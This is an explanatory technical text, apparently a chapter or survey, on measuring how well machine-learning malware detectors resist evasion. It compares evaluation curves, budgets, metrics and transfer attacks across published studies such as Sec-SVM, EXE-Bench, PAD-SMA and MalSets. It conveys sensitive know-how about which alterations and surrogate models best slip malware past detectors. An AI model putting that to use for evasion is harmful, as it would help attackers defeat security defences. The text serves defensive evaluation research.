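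They averaged their results over ten runs. In each run, they picked 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half and kept the other half for attackers who needed a surrogate. The remaining apps, almost 67,000, formed the test set. About 64,000 of those must have been harmless, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant roughly 640 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8% of its value. The operating point was far more precise than in the PDF study.

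The hardened detector, called Sec-SVM, was the variant with capped weights. To see why capping helps, let w_max be the largest weight, ignoring its sign. K changes can lower the score by at most:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K × w_max

The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in the hardened one. A hypothetical file that scores 3 points above the threshold would therefore need at least two changes to evade the standard detector and at least seven to evade the hardened one. This comparison is simplified, because limiting the weights also changes how far above the threshold each file scores.

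The researchers used the curve itself to choose the lower and upper limits on the weights. They tried nine combinations and picked the one with the highest weighted sum of the detection rate without an attack and the average detection rate under white-box attacks with growing budgets. The second rate counted one hundredth as much as the first, so that hardening the detector would not lower its ordinary detection rate much. A third detector also evened out the weights, by averaging 50 linear models, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and half the features.

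At a 1% false-alarm rate, the averaged detector caught more than 96% of unaltered malware, and the standard and hardened detectors caught slightly less. All three evasion curves therefore started at a similar low level, and the later differences between them came almost entirely from the attack.

Under the white-box attack, the standard detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and the hardened detector's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although fifteen is 7.5 times two.

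The study also included an approximate control for untargeted changes. The researchers ran about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections through a commercial tool that disguises an app's code. The tool's makers designed it to protect legitimate apps from copying, and it took no account of which features the detectors relied on. Some of its seven treatments altered the code far more than a change of two features, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate stayed at 90% or higher, a smaller drop than two well-chosen changes caused.

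The researchers also tried an attack that used only statistics about which features are common in harmless apps. It was less effective than the white-box attack for the same number of changes, but with a large enough budget it made the malware's features almost indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. Demontis and colleagues note that no learning method can separate the two classes at that point, so the weakness lies in the features themselves. The hardened detector's advantage is at small and moderate budgets.

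The hardened detector gave larger weights to features typical of malware than to features typical of harmless apps, so the best attack on it mostly removed features, while the best attack on the standard detector mostly added them. A test that only allows attackers to add features probably overstates the hardened detector's robustness more than the standard detector's.

A later curve for the same type of linear detector is hard to compare with these results. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022) reports that adding 12 features halved the accuracy of a support vector machine trained on DREBIN data. The attacker could add only permissions, and the plot shows accuracy, not detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. The data consisted of 12,000 harmless and 550 malicious apps. In a test set with those proportions, missing every malicious app would lower accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points, so the plotted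 accuracy must come from a set with a much larger share of malware, perhaps malware alone. Without the false-alarm rate, it is impossible to tell whether this detector was actually harder to evade than the one that fell to 60% after two changes.

Demontis and colleagues called their method "clearly not bulletproof" and listed its performance against well-informed attackers among its limitations. In 2020, *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* still used the hardened detector as its case study of how to strengthen a system against evasion, but by then other researchers had also attacked it.

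Pierazzi and colleagues chose the hardened detector for their 2019 attack on working apps because it forces an attacker to change more features. Their attack, which had no fixed limit on added features, got every app that their tool could process past the detector. This is compatible with the 2017 curve, in which detection fell as the attacker's budget grew. Hardening raises the number of changes an attacker needs, but an attacker can make that many changes and still have a working app.

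## Units of change and ways to compare curves

The DREBIN curves show change as the number of features altered, while studies of Windows programs usually measure it in bytes. Some attacks also have a query limit. The unit determines which alterations look small. Researchers also tend to reduce each curve to a single number to rank detectors, and any such number leaves out part of the curve.

### What each unit leaves out

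A count of changed features gives every change the same weight, although adding a permission takes less work than adding a working block of code. The same count is also a larger change for an app with fewer features. The median app in the Hypercube collection has 199 strings, according to Herzog and colleagues, so ten added features lengthen its list by 5%, compared with 42% for an app with 24 strings.

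Herzog and colleagues count code fragments instead. Their attacker copies up to 100 fragments from harmless apps into each malicious one, and a single fragment can add several features. The pool holds 33,280 fragments, but many of them change a detector's input in the same way. Only 3,143 have distinct effects on detectors that use a list of 10,000 features, compared with 7,694 for a detector that reads every string. A budget of 100 fragments therefore gives the attacker more options against the detector that reads every string.

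For Windows programs, the main choices are bytes replaced or inserted, edit distance and file growth. Here is how some of them describe four invented alterations to a 400 KB program:

| Alteration | Edit distance | File growth | Effect on the first 100 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite 100 bytes near the start | Up to 100 bytes | 0% | Up to 100 bytes differ |
| Insert 4 KB near the start | 4 KB | 1% | 4 KB is new and the rest shifts |
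| Swap two neighbouring 50 KB blocks near the end | Up to 100 KB | 0% | None |
| Add 2 MB at the end | 2 MB | About 500% | None |

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other. It suits programs because an insertion shifts everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison would count almost every later byte as changed. But edit distance doesn't reflect where the new bytes are or what they contain. Adding two megabytes of zeros counts the same as adding two megabytes copied from harmless software, and both count in full even if the detector doesn't read them.

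File growth does not count bytes that the attacker overwrites in place. A percentage limit, such as the 5% allowed to MalGuise, also permits more new content in larger programs. At 5%, the attacker can add 5 KB to a 100 KB program and 500 KB to a 10 MB one.

The number of queries measures the work of finding an evasive file, not the size of the change. An attacker could add 2 MB and succeed on the first query. White-box attacks need no queries to the deployed detector, but they take computing time. Herzog and colleagues estimate that each step of their white-box attack takes about a billion arithmetic operations against an ordinary neural network and about a million against their own detector, for which they found a shortcut.

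A curve plotted against one unit depends on the limits set for the other units. If a study plots results against edit distance but stops every attack after 500 queries, the curve may flatten because the attacker ran out of queries.

### Why programs have no invisible change

Image-style limits fit programs poorly, partly because victims never look at a program's bytes. Byte values are also codes, so two close values can have very different meanings, whereas a slightly brighter pixel looks nearly the same. In code for Intel processors, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so changing a byte by one can reverse a program's logic. By contrast, adding two megabytes of data that the program never uses can leave its behaviour unchanged.

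An altered program either meets or fails the real requirements, such as still running and doing the same harm, so a distance cannot measure them. A practical upper limit on the change has to come from another source, for example the largest attachment that a mail server accepts.

Features that are either present or absent cause a similar problem. Carlini and Wagner's CW attack, designed for images, keeps the total change small by spreading it over many tiny adjustments. DREBIN features can only be 0 or 1, so researchers have to round the result, which can undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared two common rounding methods with one they designed for such features. With the better of the common methods, the CW attack succeeded 49% of the time against an undefended neural network and 8% of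 the time against a hardened detector called PAD-SMA. With the new method, it succeeded 100% and 37% of the time. Ordinary rounding would therefore have led researchers to overestimate the robustness of both detectors.

### When two curves cross

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built their own white-box attack, σ-binary, which searches for the fewest feature changes that let an app evade. They tested it on eight detectors, using DREBIN features from 23,196 Android apps, half of them malicious. Four of the detectors show how curves can differ:

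- An undefended neural network.
- AT-rFGSM, the same kind of network trained partly on malware altered by one type of attack.
- AT-MaxMA, trained on malware altered by a mixture of attacks.
- PAD-SMA, which adds a second model that looks for signs of alteration. The researchers trained both models on altered malware and counted an app as flagged if either one objected.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Evasion, at most 10 changes | At most 50 | No limit | Median changes per successful evasion |
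|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

The researchers attacked all the malicious test apps, so these appear to be evasion rates. It makes little difference here, because the detectors missed at most 2.1% of the malware before the attack.

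AT-MaxMA is harder to evade at 10 and 50 changes, but PAD-SMA is slightly harder to evade when the attacker has no limit, so their curves cross somewhere above 50 changes. The choice between them depends on how many changes an attacker can realistically make.

The 25-point gap at 50 changes is better evidence than the two-point gap at the end. Measured curves are lower bounds, and a slightly better attack could push both detectors close to 100%, and then the curves might never cross. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two-point gap. The study reports attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, although a random fifth of its 11,583 malicious apps would be about 2,300. Either number is large enough to make a two-point gap more than sampling error.

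The difference in false-alarm rates is a bigger problem. AT-MaxMA flags three times as many harmless apps as the undefended network, which would reduce evasion even if its training had achieved nothing else. Some of its 71-point advantage at ten changes may come from this stricter flagging, and the study does not compare the two at an equal false-alarm rate. AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA have similar false-alarm rates, so comparing them is fairer.

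### What a single number loses

The simplest summary is the evasion rate at one budget. It is easy to understand, but the choice of budget can determine which detector ranks first. AT-MaxMA ranks first at a budget of 50 changes, while PAD-SMA ranks first when the budget is unlimited. Reporting the rate at three or four budgets avoids most of this problem and takes one line of a table.

Another summary is the median smallest budget, the number of changes at which half the malware evades detection. It doesn't show how few changes the easiest files need. Two detectors could both have a median of 20 even if 40% of the malware evades one after a single change and none evades the other with fewer than 19.

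The median becomes misleading if researchers calculate it only from successful attacks, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did. In one of their tests, where the attacker did not know about PAD-SMA's second model, only 3.32% of the malware evaded PAD-SMA, with a median of two changes. Four weaker defences in the same test had a median of four changes, although between 61% and 98% of the malware evaded them. By this measure, PAD-SMA looks the easiest to evade, even though it stopped almost all the malware. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting files that never evade as needing an unlimited number of changes. PAD-SMA would then have no finite median, because fewer than half the files evaded it.

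The third option is the area under the detection curve, which uses every budget up to some maximum M. Dividing the area by M gives a score from 0 to 1. If bᵢ is the smallest budget at which file i evades, the score is:

area / M = average over all files of min(bᵢ, M) / M

The area is the average of the smallest budget each file needs to evade, as a fraction of M, with M used for files that never evade. Large budgets therefore dominate the average. If M is 4 MB, a file that evades after 4 KB of changes counts as about 0.001, one that evades after 2 MB counts as 0.5, and one that never evades counts as 1.

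Very different detectors can therefore have equal areas. If half the malware evades one detector after 4 KB is added and the other half never evades it, the score is 0.50. A detector that all the malware evades at exactly 2 MB also scores 0.50. An attacker who can add only 4 KB gets half the malware past the first detector and none past the second. Raising M to 40 MB leaves the first score at 0.50 and cuts the second to 0.05.

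### EXE-Bench

The EXE-Bench comparison by Ponte and colleagues ranks 30 Windows malware detectors partly by such an area. The researchers trained all 30 on the same data, taken from a collection of 749,986 files dated 2017 or earlier. One detector applies decision trees to the EMBER features, which experts designed to describe a file's headers, sections, imported functions and byte statistics. Five are neural networks that read a program's bytes directly or as an image. The other 24 are certified versions of four of those networks.

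The researchers set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, except on the certified models, whose voting schemes they did not change. For the robustness test, they used 5,000 test-set programs that were not packed (no tool had compressed or disguised their contents). These programs come from the same period as the training data, which favours the detectors.

Three attacks altered the programs without changing their behavior. The first could rewrite an old header that Windows keeps for compatibility. The second could insert up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, and the third could add between 5 and 50 sections copied from harmless programs. The attacker saw the detector's responses but not its internals, and could make at most 500 queries per program. The budget was the edit distance between the original and altered files, and this distance reached several megabytes.

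| Detector | Input | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness score | F1 on files from 2019 to 2022 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Designed features | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | Up to 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | Up to 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | Up to 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | File as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
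| AvastStyleConv | Up to 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

Five of the six detectors have an F1 of at least 0.97 on unaltered files, yet their robustness scores range from 0.01 to 0.80. ResNet18 failed even against the two attacks with the smallest changes. Its overall score is still 0.61 because that score is a plain average of the benchmark's four measures, and ResNet18 does well on unaltered files and on speed. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the average, one slow certified model rose from 22nd place to 4th.

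The EMBER trees and BBDnn are nearly tied on robustness, at 0.80 and 0.79, but their curves cross. BBDnn did better only once the attacks had added a few megabytes, so if small changes are the main concern, the EMBER trees have a clearer lead than these figures indicate.

There is also a problem with the formula for the curve. As printed, it defines the detection rate at budget ε as:

(altered files that the detector flags and that lie within distance ε of the original) / (all altered files)

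The share of malicious files that evade detection within a budget ε can never fall as ε grows, because a larger ε adds files to the count and removes none. A detection curve should decrease with ε instead, so it is usually defined as one minus this share.

The two definitions weight the files differently. Under the usual one, the area depends mostly on resistance to changes of several megabytes. Under the printed one, a flagged file counts at every budget from its own distance up to M, so files with small changes count most. It is unclear from the published description which calculation produced the scores. Differences as wide as 0.80 against 0.01 would probably remain under either definition, since the researchers tested the detectors on largely the same altered files, but a difference of a few hundredths may not.

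Ponte and colleagues, who measure performance over time, make a good argument against using the area under a curve: it gives a period with two files the same weight as one with a hundred. They instead weight each period by its number of files. The robustness curve has a similar weakness. It pools attacks of different kinds, and a wide range of distances with few altered files can contribute more to the area than a narrow range with many. The kind of attack also changes with distance. Small distances come mostly from rewritten headers and short insertions, and large ones from copied sections, so a drop in the curve may reflect the type of content as much as the amount.

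#### A short input window

BBDnn reads at most 100 KB of a program. If an attack adds two megabytes beyond that point, the edit distance grows by two megabytes while the detector's input stays the same. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of BBDnn's robustness.

This kind of resistance holds against the attacks in the benchmark, but it may disappear if an attacker puts the same content where the detector reads it. A detector with a short window also misses any malicious content beyond it. A fairer test would measure the change within the detector's input, or add an attack confined to that input.

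However, the window cannot be the whole explanation, because NGramConv and AvastStyleConv read about a quarter as much as MalConv and both scored lower. BBDnn also has a different internal design, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of design and window.

#### Transferred files and certified models

Attacking the 24 certified models directly would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers tested them only with transfer attacks, using files altered to evade the other six detectors. They tested each of those six on transferred files and on files altered to evade that particular detector, so the certified models had the easier test.

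That makes the result for BBDnn more convincing. All six of its certified versions scored lower than the original, between 0.45 and 0.62, despite their advantage. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the copied sections filled many of the pieces these models vote on with harmless-looking content. The apparent improvements from certification in other models are less convincing, because a direct attack might have removed them. AvastStyleConv rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.19, and NGramConv rose from 0.06 to as much as 0.15.

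The certified models also have no fixed false-alarm rate, so one of them, BBDnnRS, may score well on robustness largely because it flags so many files. It has the third-highest robustness score, 0.62, but its F1 on unaltered files is only 0.67. A detector that flagged every file in this test set would have an F1 of about 0.70. If BBDnnRS catches at least 62% of unaltered malware, as its robustness score suggests, its F1 implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 25% or more.

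### How a weak attack flatters a curve

The σ-binary attack got 36.34% of the malware past PAD-SMA with at most 10 changes, and 94.56% with no limit. PAD-SMA had looked very robust in earlier tests. According to Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, those tests had put its accuracy above 83.45% under 15 attacks with no limit on changes, so less than 16.55% of the malware evaded it.

The new attack, σ-binary, explains only part of the rise. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran older attacks against PAD-SMA, giving them 10,000 steps and tuning them to each detector. One version of PGD evaded it 79.90% of the time, and an attack that simply makes malware resemble harmless apps did so 67.20% of the time. If the two studies tested similar versions of PAD-SMA, longer searches, better tuning and better rounding account for most of the rise, and σ-binary accounts for the last 15 percentage points.

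The attacker's knowledge made an even larger difference. With σ-binary, 3.32% of the malware evaded PAD-SMA when the attack ignored the detector's second model, and 94.56% did when the attack took that model into account. The detector and its thresholds were the same in both tests. The first test produced an almost flat curve, which looks the same on a plot as the curve of a strong defence.

All these results for PAD-SMA come at a false-alarm rate of 10.43%, about ten times the conventional 1%. Reducing the rate to 1% would require higher thresholds, and every altered app that already evades detection would still do so. The evasion rate at ten changes would therefore be at least 36.34%, and perhaps far higher. The high false-alarm rate strengthens the conclusion that PAD-SMA can be evaded, but it also means the results cannot show how PAD-SMA would compare with the other defences at 1%. The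 results are also limited because σ-binary altered lists of features, and 94.56% of the malware was not built into working apps.

### Detectors with a flat curve

For a monotone detector, whose score cannot fall when an attacker adds features, a flat curve needs no such suspicion. The best-performing one in the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues is their own MalSets, which scores an Android app in four steps:

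1. An existing text model turns each of the app's strings into a list of 3,072 numbers. This works for any string, including ones that first appeared after training.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value found among all the app's strings.
4. The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maximums plus a constant, and no weight is negative.

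With S for the app's strings, φⱼ(s) for the j-th number that string s produces, and rⱼ for the maximum in position j:

rⱼ(S) = max of φⱼ(s) over all s in S

score(S) = b + w₁r₁(S) + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀(S), with every w ≥ 0

If the attacker adds a set of strings T, each maximum becomes the larger of rⱼ(S) and rⱼ(T), so neither the maxima nor the score can fall.

The curve therefore stays at its starting height, whatever the unit of the budget. This proof guaranteed that no attack in the benchmark would evade MalSets, so those tests mainly check that the software works as intended. Ruling out negative weights in only part of a network does not give the same protection. When Herzog and colleagues did this in the last layer alone, the network's F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5% and the white-box attack still succeeded every time.

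The price of monotonicity is lower performance on unaltered apps, because harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour:

| Type of detector | F1 without the restriction | F1 when monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

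If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious app, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features and 3% when it reads every string.

A longer list also helps the older designs. With 100,000 features, the monotone trees reached an F1 of 28.2%, which cuts MalSets's lead over them from about 14 points to 10. A version of MalSets restricted to that same fixed list, with no text model, reached 40.5%, slightly more than MalSets itself, so reading every string does not seem to be the main reason it beats the older monotone detectors. Keeping maximums explains only a little of the lead, because a version that used sums instead still reached 36.3%. Much of the rest may come from the small network that processes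 each string separately, or from differences in training.

Whether the guarantee is worth ten points of F1 depends on how common attacks are. The unrestricted version of MalSets has an F1 of 48.1% without an attack, but 96.5% of the malware it flagged evaded detection under the white-box attack. Monthly retraining that included attacked apps repaired much of this damage. The unrestricted version's F1 under attack was then 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how far the attacker pushed each app, compared with 38.4% for MalSets. Someone who retrains every month and seldom sees such attacks could reasonably prefer the unrestricted version.

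When a curve is flat, the only figure to compare is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The benchmark's result tables give F1 but no false-alarm rates, so they do not show what detection rate MalSets's flat curve would have at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The guarantee also covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. MalSets' score depends on at most 200 strings, the ones that supply the maximums, so removing a few of them might lower it considerably, but no test has measured the curve for removals.

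Extending the guarantee to Windows would take more than retraining. The EMBER features include byte statistics, and an attacker could lower some of these without deleting anything, because adding content to a program reduces the share of every byte value that is less common in the new content than in the original program.

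## Black-box attacks and plain test error

Many of the evasion curves so far come from white-box attacks. Studies of black-box attacks, which rely on a surrogate model or on queries to the target, often report plain test error at a few budgets instead of an evasion curve. These test errors can be points on an evasion curve only if the test set contains only attacked malware and the threshold is the one used for the curve.

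### What test error hides

Suppose a test set has 10,000 files, of which 400 are malware. One detector has a false-alarm rate of 3% and another has 0.5% (all figures invented).

| | 3% detector, no attack | 3% detector, attacked | 0.5% detector, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless files flagged | 288 | 288 | 48 |
| Malware missed | 20 | 240 | 300 |
| Evasion rate | 5% | 60% | 75% |
| Test error | 3.08% | 5.28% | 3.48% |

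The attack lets 220 more malicious files past the 3% detector, but the test error rises by only 2.2 percentage points. With π for the share of malware in the test set, E for the evasion rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

test error = πE + (1 − π)F

Here malware makes up 4% of the test set (π = 0.04), so the evasion rate has to rise by 25 percentage points to add one percentage point to the test error. Even a detector that never flagged anything would have a lower test error, 4%.

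Under attack, the 0.5% detector has the lower test error because it raises 240 fewer false alarms than the 3% detector and misses only 60 more malware files. That ranking depends on the share of test files that are malware. If it were more than one in seven, the 3% detector would have the lower test error against the same attack.

The 3% detector has the lower evasion rate, but it also flags six times as many harmless files. If its threshold were raised until it flagged only 0.5% of them, its evasion rate would stay at 60% or rise. It would still be the harder detector to evade if the rate rose to 70%, but not if it rose to 85%, and the table doesn't show how far it would rise. A fair ranking requires measuring both evasion rates at the same false-alarm rate.

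Test error is a suitable measure when the test set has the same mix of files as real use and a false alarm does as much harm as a miss. Malware detection rarely meets either condition, because malware is much rarer than harmless software.

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of transfer attacks on malware detectors, relies on accuracy, which is one minus test error. Its target, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had an accuracy of 88.20% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.9557 before the attack. Neither figure identifies an operating point. The study also combines several results into a 100-point index. The ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy without an attack contributes up to 40 points, and one minus the attack success rate contributes up to another 40. A detector that flagged every file would keep its accuracy under attack and have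 an attack success rate of zero, so it would earn all 80 points.

### When the two measures agree

If the test set contains only attacked malware, π is 1 and the formula reduces to test error = E, so the two measures are equal if they use the same threshold. Plain test error often uses the classifier's default threshold, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a false-alarm rate of 0.5% requires a threshold of 0.7, an altered file that scores 0.6 counts as detected in the test error but as an evasion on the curve.

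If the test set also has harmless files, a reader who knows π and F can work back to the evasion rate:

E = (test error − (1 − π)F) / π

For the attacked 3% detector, this gives an evasion rate of (5.28% − 2.88%) / 0.04 = 60%. With 4% malware, rounding the test error to the nearest whole percent leaves the evasion rate uncertain by 12.5 percentage points either way.

### One study with both measures

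In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (released in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019), Demontis and colleagues used test error and evasion rate side by side. They ran the same kinds of attack on images of handwritten digits and on Android malware.

For the digits, models had to tell 8s from 9s in pictures of 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. The attacker altered pictures of both digits to make models mistake each for the other. Each altered picture could be at most a Euclidean distance of 5 from the original. Test error is a natural measure for this task because neither digit is the harmless class, the two are about equally common, and a mistake in either direction counts the same. A fixed false-alarm rate would make little sense, because the attack changes the pictures in both classes.

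For malware, the researchers used the DREBIN data with 5,000 features. They trained models on 30,000 apps and kept 66,944 for testing. They drew 1,000 malicious apps from the test set and let the attacker add between 0 and 30 features to each but remove none. They measured the evasion rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

The white-box results appear as full security evaluation curves, with budgets from 0 to 30, while the black-box results appear as tables of test error at 5, 10 and 30 added features. The black-box attacker knew which features the target used, but not its training data or model type, and could not query it. This attacker trained a surrogate model on separate data and altered the malware to evade the surrogate.

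### How to read a cell

Each table has a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. These are some of the cells for 30 added features. A "complex" model's settings let it follow its training data closely, while a "simple" model's settings force a smoother fit. SVM stands for support vector machine, and a ridge classifier is another kind of linear model.

| Surrogate | Target: complex linear SVM | Target: simple linear SVM | Target: complex neural network | Target: deep random forest |
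|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex linear SVM | 96% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Simple linear SVM | 94% | 90% | 84% | 11% |
| Complex ridge classifier | 52% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Complex neural network | 99% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| *No attack* | 13% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| *White-box attack* | 100% | 95% | 100% | not tested |

The researchers altered malicious apps to get the lowest scores they could from a simple linear SVM. The complex neural network then classified 84% of those apps as harmless, which is the figure in the SVM's row. Without an attack, the network missed 5% of malicious apps.

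Black-box results can depend heavily on the surrogate. In the column for the simple linear SVM, evasion ranges from 10% to 90% across surrogates, with the same malware and budget in every row. A study that used only the ridge classifier as its surrogate would have found the attack slightly less effective than no attack.

The paper does not state the threshold used for the black-box cells in its tables. It defines the evasion rate at 0.5% false alarms for the whole experiment, then reports "only the value of test error" for the black-box case. The cells are computed from altered malware alone, so each one is an evasion rate at some threshold. That threshold is probably the one for 0.5% false alarms, because the paper introduces that measure for white-box and black-box attacks together and prints white-box results in the same tables. The figures do not confirm this, because the twelve targets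 missed between 5% and 13% of the malware without an attack, which is plausible both at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and at many models' default thresholds.

### What a table leaves out

The researchers had good reason to use tables, because ten surrogates, twelve targets and two sizes of surrogate training set gave 240 combinations, and a plot with 240 curves would be unreadable. In a table, a reader can look down a column for the surrogate most dangerous to one target, or along a row for the targets that one surrogate threatens. Computing time probably didn't prevent finer steps, because an attacker can test files altered against one surrogate on all twelve targets with little computation.

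Evasion rates at only three budgets leave large gaps. When a simple linear SVM served as surrogate for a target of the same type trained on different data, evasion was 24% with 5 added features, 38% with 10 and 90% with 30. The median number of features needed for evasion could therefore be anywhere between 10 and 30. A white-box attack on the same target reached 27%, 56% and 95%, which is 3, 18 and 5 points higher. The difference may have been larger at some other budget, so its maximum is unknown.

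The evasion curves for two targets can also cross between the reported budgets, so reporting only one budget can hide a change in ranking. In one comparison, the surrogate was a simple logistic regression model, and the targets were a simple linear SVM and a complex SVM with a curved boundary. At 5 features, the attack evaded the linear SVM more often (17% against 12%). At 10 features it evaded the curved one more often (27% against 24%), and at 30 the linear one again (74% against 69%). These gaps are small, but if they are real, the curves cross at least twice.

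In a transfer attack, the share of malware that evades the target can even fall as the attack adds more features. With the complex ridge classifier as surrogate, the share that evaded a simple SVM with a curved boundary was 8% before the attack, 7% with 5 added features, 6% with 10 and 3% with 30. The added features lowered the surrogate's malware score but raised the target's.

Adding a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those the classifier learned from, can have a similar effect. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports transfer attacks on malware classifiers with and without one. Against the classifiers alone, attack success generally rose with the perturbation budget. When the altered files also had to get past the drift detector CADE, success fell at large budgets, and how fast it fell depended on the surrogate. With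 another drift detector, Transcendent, the surrogate whose success fell faster under CADE could do better than the other at large budgets. A table would need to cover a range of budgets to show the decline in success without understating the danger.

### How much an attack loses in transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for this loss. They measure an attack's progress by the target's loss, which for malware is the score with its sign reversed, so a rise in loss is an equal fall in score.

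The gradient is a list of numbers that give, for each feature, how fast the loss changes when that feature changes. Write g for the target's gradient and ĝ for the surrogate's. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε and access only to the surrogate moves the file a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. If the loss changes along a straight line, the target's loss rises by:

transfer rise = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖g‖ = white-box rise

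Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The transfer attack lowers the target's score as much as the white-box attack does if the gradients point the same way, and not at all if they are at right angles. Suppose ε is 1, ‖g‖ is 2 and θ is 60 degrees. The white-box attack lowers the target's score by 2 and the transfer attack by 1, so a malicious file that scores 1.5 above the threshold evades the detector only in the white-box attack.

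The same thing happens when the attacker adds features. Suppose four features have weights of −0.9, −0.8, −0.1 and 0.2 in a linear target, and −0.7, −0.2, −0.8 and −0.1 in the surrogate. With a budget of two features, a white-box attacker adds the first and second, which have the lowest weights in the target, and lowers its score by 1.7. An attacker who sees only the surrogate adds the first and third, which have the lowest weights there, and lowers the target's score by only 1.0.

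In the slides for their talk, Demontis and colleagues describe the alignment of the gradients (cos θ) as the ratio of the black-box rise in loss to the white-box rise. Its correlation with the ratio of actual test errors was 0.91 for digits at a budget of 1, but 0.69 for DREBIN at 5 added features. The weaker fit is not surprising, since the formula assumes small, continuous changes, whereas an attacker on DREBIN switches whole features on.

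#### When a transfer attack beats the white-box attack

The bound holds for a white-box attack that is optimal within its budget against a linear loss. When the detector's score is nonlinear, a real white-box attack is a search that can get stuck at a local optimum. A search on a smoother surrogate may find an altered file that works better against the target than the one the white-box attack found.

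Demontis and colleagues report that attacks on a surrogate beat attacks on the target itself in some of their poisoning tests, and they note that earlier work had seen the same in evasion attacks. In their DREBIN evasion tables, no black-box result is higher than the white-box result for the same target and budget. To strengthen the white-box attack against nonlinear models, they started the search both from the original file and from a point closer to a randomly chosen harmless one.

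Some defences make the problem worse by damaging the gradient an attacker needs while leaving the boundary between the classes almost where it was. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes this effect, called gradient masking. A white-box attack on such a model fails, but files altered against an undefended surrogate still get through. The paper also reports distances between the boundaries of digit-recognition networks. Along the direction of an attack, the boundary of an undefended network was on average 1.64 away from a test picture. That boundary was 0.32 from the boundary of another undefended network and 0.63 from that of a network trained to resist attacks. An attack that moved each picture a distance of 5 could easily cross all three.

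If a transfer attack evades a detector more often than a white-box attack with the same budget and rules, the white-box attack was too weak.

A detector that withstands attack files transferred from another model may still fail against a white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit task on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although the models were not robust to direct attacks.

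### Simple surrogates and random forests

In the DREBIN tests, simple surrogates generally produced more transferable attacks than complex ones of the same type. These are the average evasion rates over all twelve targets at 30 added features:

| Surrogate type | Complex | Simple |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 43% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 53% | 64% |
| Ridge classifier | 25% | 44% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 51% | 62% |
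| Neural network | 58% | 62% |

Demontis and colleagues explain this by how much a model changes when it is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. A complex model's score has many small dips that depend on its particular training files, and an attack can end in one that the target probably lacks. A simple model's score is smoother and more stable, so an attack has to exploit broader patterns that other models also learn. However, evading a simple surrogate takes larger changes.

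The surrogate did not need much data either. With only a fifth of the surrogate training set, the simple linear SVM still averaged 59%.

These are averages, and individual targets can differ. Against the complex ridge classifier, the complex linear SVM was a better surrogate than the simple one, with 34% evasion compared with 16%. An evaluator who wants a strong black-box test should include simple surrogates but try several types.

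Simple models were also harder to evade. With 5 added features, the white-box attack evaded the complex linear SVM 98% of the time and the simple one 27% of the time, although the two models missed almost the same share of unaltered malware.

The results for random forests were reversed between the two tasks. They did worst of all on the digits, where transferred pictures at a budget of 1 gave them a test error of 42% to 54%, while no other target exceeded 28%. The researchers inspected the trees and found decisions that depended on tiny differences. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack on digits alters almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to change some decision on every path through a tree.

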